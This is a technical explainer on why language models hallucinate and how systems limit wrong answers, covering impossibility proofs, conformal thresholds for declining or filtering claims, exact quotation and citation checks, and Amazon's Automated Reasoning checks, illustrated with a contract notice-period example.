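Making a model give the same answer every time would not make that answer correct. In an earlier example, a model wrote "60 days" on 55% of runs and the correct "90 days" on 40%. At temperature zero it would write "60 days" every time, so its accuracy on this question would fall from 40% to zero. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) treats consistency and correctness as separate questions. Consistency does help engineers reproduce a reported error and check that a fix worked.

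### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several researchers have proved that language models must make things up. Their proofs depend on assumptions that a database system may not meet.

Kalai and Vempala studied arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from general rules. They assumed that the training text contains no errors, that each document has at most one such fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model produces facts about as often as they occur in real text.

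Suppose 20% of the facts in the training text appear there only once. A standard statistical estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, then implies that about 20% of the facts in new text will be ones the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to put about that much probability on unseen statements. It can't tell which of those are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. With a 99% chance over the choice of training text, the simplest version of the result is

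hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, perfect calibration and a negligible ratio of facts to falsehoods, the rate is at least 20% − 0.7% = 19.3%.

The result doesn't apply to arithmetic or to facts that appear many times in the training text. It also has little bearing on a model that has the right contract in its prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors about a source it has been given, because a program that could recognise such errors could filter them out.

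Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved a broader result with a different method. They treat a model as any program that always produces an output, and the truth as a rule that gives one correct answer to each question. Their argument lists the models and the questions, then chooses correct answers that defeat each model in turn. With three models and invented notice periods, it looks like this:

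| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Model B | 60 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Model C | 90 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Chosen as correct | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2, model C on question 3, and so on, so every model in the list is wrong on at least one question. A longer version of the argument makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. Combining models doesn't avoid this, because Xu and colleagues treat a group of models as one larger model.

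However, the proof only shows that there is some set of correct answers that the models would get wrong in places, and real supply contracts aren't written to make models fail. The result also covers only models that learn from examples of questions and answers. Xu and colleagues say it doesn't apply when a model also gets information from a database, although they leave open how well that works at scale. A model can also avoid hallucinating by never answering.

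A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely fail in use. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. If a model fails on every question after the twentieth, only about one user in a million will ask a question it fails on. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a suitable training method with enough good data can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. Their proof doesn't show that any existing model has reached a particular rate.

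Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the first result to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". They turn the model into a classifier that counts an answer as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test the classifier on an equal mix of valid answers and random errors. The model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, minus corrections for miscalibration and for the number of valid answers. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the corrections are small, the model makes errors at least about 20% of the time.

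This result also assumes error-free training data and applies most strongly to base models, which have had only their first round of training on a large body of text. Later training can make a model less calibrated and more willing to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues also make the earlier argument that test scoring rewards guessing. They propose, for example, telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident and deducting nine points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds 90%. Adding a search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the search can fail.

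They also describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise returns "I don't know". A company could build one for notice periods by storing a figure for each contract and having employees pick the contract from a list. Like Inbenta's software, it couldn't invent an answer but could return an outdated one. It also couldn't answer whether late deliveries allow the company to leave a contract early unless someone had prepared that answer.

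### A statistical limit on wrong answers

A company that wants to answer a wider range of questions can accept some errors and try to limit how often they occur. Conformal prediction is a way to do this without knowing how the model works. The company checks a sample of answers, called the calibration set, and uses it to choose a score below which the system declines to answer.

Suppose the company wants wrong answers on at most 10% of questions. It picks 19 real questions at random, and experts label the system's answers as right or wrong. Each answer has a score between 0 and 1, which could come from a support checker or from how many models agreed. Four answers are wrong, with scores of 0.35, 0.52, 0.71 and 0.88.

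The company now gives each question a value. For a wrong answer, the value is its score. For a right answer it is minus infinity, because there is nothing to block. It then sorts the values from lowest to highest and uses the kth as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here n is the number of calibration questions, α is the permitted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 19 and α = 10%, k is 18. The 15 right answers come first, so the 18th value is 0.71. The system therefore answers only when the score is above 0.71.

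The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the new question could equally well have been any of the 20 (the 19 calibration questions and itself). The new answer can be wrong and still pass the threshold only if its value is among the two highest of the 20, and the chance of that is at most 2/20, or 10%.

The table shows other limits for the same 19 questions, with invented figures for how many right answers would pass.

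| Permitted error rate | Threshold | Right answers given (of 15) | Wrong answers given (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.35 | 14 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 10 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.88 | 3 | 0 |
| 1% | None is high enough | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer that scored 0.88 could easily be "60 days", which does well on both support and agreement. To block it, the system must also decline most of the right answers. With a limit of 1%, k would be 20, but there are only 19 values, so the system must decline everything. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 calibration questions, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 99,999.

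### Errors among the answers that users see

The 10% limit in this example applies to all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only half of them, up to 20% of its answers could be wrong without breaking the limit. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) warns that the thresholds of some conformal methods don't generally control the error rate among accepted answers, which is usually the rate a customer cares about.

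Other methods do control the error rate among the answers a system gives. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the calibration answers that pass each possible threshold to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be at that threshold. It then picks the most permissive threshold that keeps this upper estimate within the limit.

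This takes more checked answers. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses ten candidate thresholds and 90% confidence overall, so a 10% limit requires at least 44 accepted answers. The calculation is similar to the earlier 3/n one: each threshold is allowed a 1% chance of a false pass, and 0.9^44 is just under 1%. For a 1% limit, the same calculation gives 459 accepted answers, all of them right.

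Any system must decline some questions if its model's error rate is above the allowed limit. If a model is wrong on 20% of questions and the system may give wrong answers to at most 5% of all questions, it has to decline at least 15%, even if it can identify every error from its scores. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a minimum of this kind and describes cases where certifying a model's output is impossible.

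### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

A long answer may be worth keeping even if one sentence is doubtful. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) used GPT-4 to split its answers into separate claims, then removed those that scored below a conformal threshold. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every remaining claim is correct. One of the best scoring methods was to generate five more answers and count how many contained the claim, so repeated answers from one model can provide the scores used for calibration.

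In a short biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method removed the date and place of birth and a statement about award nominations, and kept the description of his career. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers by hand for each of three tests. On biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from roughly 25% to 80%. On questions people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points.

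In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied the same idea to a system that searches up to three times before it answers. For each test, they repeatedly split 60 questions into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table shows their results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

| Target | Questions that still got an answer | Of those, answers with every claim supported |
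|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 89.1% |

At the 95% target, about 11% of the answers users received contained an unsupported claim. The system met its target anyway, because an answer with all its claims removed counts as fully supported. About 2% of all questions got an answer with an unsupported claim, but 83% got no answer. GPT-6 Luna graded its own claims in this test, so the figures don't include any errors it missed.

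Some guarantees apply to something other than a single answer. *TRAQ* (2023) returns a set of answers and guarantees that, with high probability, a correct one is among them. For the supply contract, the set "60 days, 90 days" would satisfy this guarantee, but the employee would still have to choose. *C-RAG* (2024) calculates an upper limit on the risk of a bad output from a RAG system. On four datasets, this limit was consistently lower with retrieval than without. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction before the model writes, to keep only passages that probably come from the right source.

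### When the limit stops applying

A conformal limit applies to the average error rate across all questions, so a system can meet it and still have a very high error rate on one group of questions. Suppose 90% of an employer's questions are about contracts that nobody has amended, and the system answers 2% of those wrong. The other 10% are about amended contracts, and it answers 82% of those wrong. The average error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%, so the system meets a 10% limit.

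If the company then amends more contracts and questions about them rise to 30% of the total, the average becomes 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 82% = 26%. The average rises because the new questions no longer resemble the calibration set, even though the model and threshold are unchanged. The company would need a new sample to detect this change.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered claims from a smaller model, the share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left far more outputs empty.

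Calibrating separately for each kind of question can help. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a system that returns passages supporting a claim and passages contradicting it. On a dataset unlike the one used for calibration, the system included a valid passage up to 12.7 percentage points less often than guaranteed. Calibrating each group separately closed much of the gap for supporting passages. The supply company could set one threshold for amended contracts and another for the rest, though it would need enough labelled questions of each kind.

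The limit also depends on what the experts label as wrong. If they check only whether an answer is supported, the limit won't cover supported answers that are false. Jenkins and Cardei similarly note that their own method can't recover evidence that the search never found.

### Exact checks on quotations, citations and numbers

Ordinary software can give a hard guarantee about a narrower property if it can check that property completely. RobustRAG's proof, which holds when the number of bad passages is limited, is one example. Checks on quotations, citations and query results are simpler and don't depend on how many passages are bad.

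To check a quotation, the program searches the stored document for the exact words and blocks the answer if they aren't there. In a safer design, the model returns only a document number and the positions where the quotation starts and ends, and the software copies the text, so the model can't alter the wording. The guarantee covers only the stored text. If a scanner misread "80" as "60" when the document entered the database, the program will copy the mistake.

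An exact quotation can still mislead. The 60-day clause, for example, appears word for word in the 2022 contract. A model could also quote "the buyer may leave on 30 days' notice" and omit the condition that follows, "if the supplier has missed two deliveries". Jenkins and Cardei cite a real case in which two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph reported 40,625 and 40,627 confirmed coronavirus cases. A quotation from either version would pass a check for exact wording, but the two lead to opposite answers about whether there were fewer than 40,626 cases.

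Matching citation labels to stored documents rules out invented sources, as long as the software blocks any citation it can't match. But an unsupported claim such as "There is no fee for leaving early (2025 amendment)" would still pass, because the amendment exists even though it doesn't mention fees.

When the answer is a number, the software runs a database query and puts the result into a fixed sentence that the model can't edit, such as "212 contracts have a recorded notice period longer than 60 days." The database did return 212, but if the notice period is blank for another 40 contracts, a standard SQL comparison leaves those out without an error message. A manager who reads 212 as the total could undercount by up to 40. Showing the number of blank entries in the same sentence would fix this, if whoever wrote the template thought to include it.

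These guarantees cover only the part of the answer that the software controls. If the model adds "so you can leave in two months" after a verified quotation, that addition has no more protection than any other text the model writes.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a tool that tries to check the meaning of an answer with formal logic. A company uploads a document of its rules, and the service drafts a policy from it, according to the AWS News Blog. The policy has variables, each with a name, a type and a description in ordinary language, and rules that connect them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives examples such as `(=> isFullTime eligibleForBenefits)`, which means anyone who works full-time is eligible for benefits.

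The 2025 amendment could become a policy with two variables. `noticeDays` is a whole number, and `noticeIsValid` is true or false. The rule would be:

`(=> (< noticeDays 90) (not noticeIsValid))`

Under this rule, notice of less than 90 days isn't valid. Suppose an employee asks whether 60 days' notice is enough and the model answers yes. The service uses the descriptions to turn this exchange into `noticeDays = 60` and `noticeIsValid = true`. A logic program then uses the rule to derive that `noticeIsValid` must be false, and reports a contradiction. This step involves no guessing, so its conclusion is correct if the rules and values are correct.

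AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that the checks can point out unstated assumptions, where a response fits the policy but doesn't address every relevant rule. For example, they might flag a reply that 90 days is enough if the policy also requires written notice.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This figure describes how well the tool classifies responses, and "up to" means that 99% is the maximum. It doesn't mean that 99% of a system's answers are correct or that the tool catches 99% of errors.

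Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, of which 900 are correct, and the tool approves 99% of the correct ones, or 891. If it also approves 10 of the 100 wrong ones, about 1.1% of the approved responses are wrong. If it approves 50 of the wrong ones, 5.3% of the approved responses are wrong. The 99% figure could also mean that 99% of the approved responses are correct. A buyer should ask AWS which meaning it intends and which policies the test used.

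AWS also promises "provable assurance", even though the accuracy figure is below 100%. This is probably because the proof covers only the logic, while the accuracy figure covers the whole process, including translation from ordinary language. *VERAFI* (2025) explains that the tool's underlying method uses language models to translate text into formal rules, and a model can mistranslate.

The policy itself can be wrong. If the company uploads only the 2022 contract, the rule will require 60 days, and the tool will find that an answer of "60 days" follows the policy. The drafting model could also turn "at least 90 days" into "more than 90 days". Some rules, such as a duty to give "reasonable notice", have no exact translation. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), a repost of an AWS article, warns that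 the method needs precise rules and can't handle ambiguous situations or subjective decisions.

Errors can also enter when the service translates each question and answer into logic. Suppose a policy requires 90 days' notice, and an employee plans to give three months' notice on 28 February 2027 and leave on 28 May, which is 89 days later. If the service records "three months" as `noticeDays = 90`, the logic program will correctly conclude that 90 days is enough, but the actual notice will be a day short.

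The tool reports the rules and values behind its conclusion, so people can check the translation themselves. A contract manager can review the rule once after each amendment. The employee can check the value in each reply, and would have a fair chance of noticing the error if the reply gave both dates as well as "90 days".
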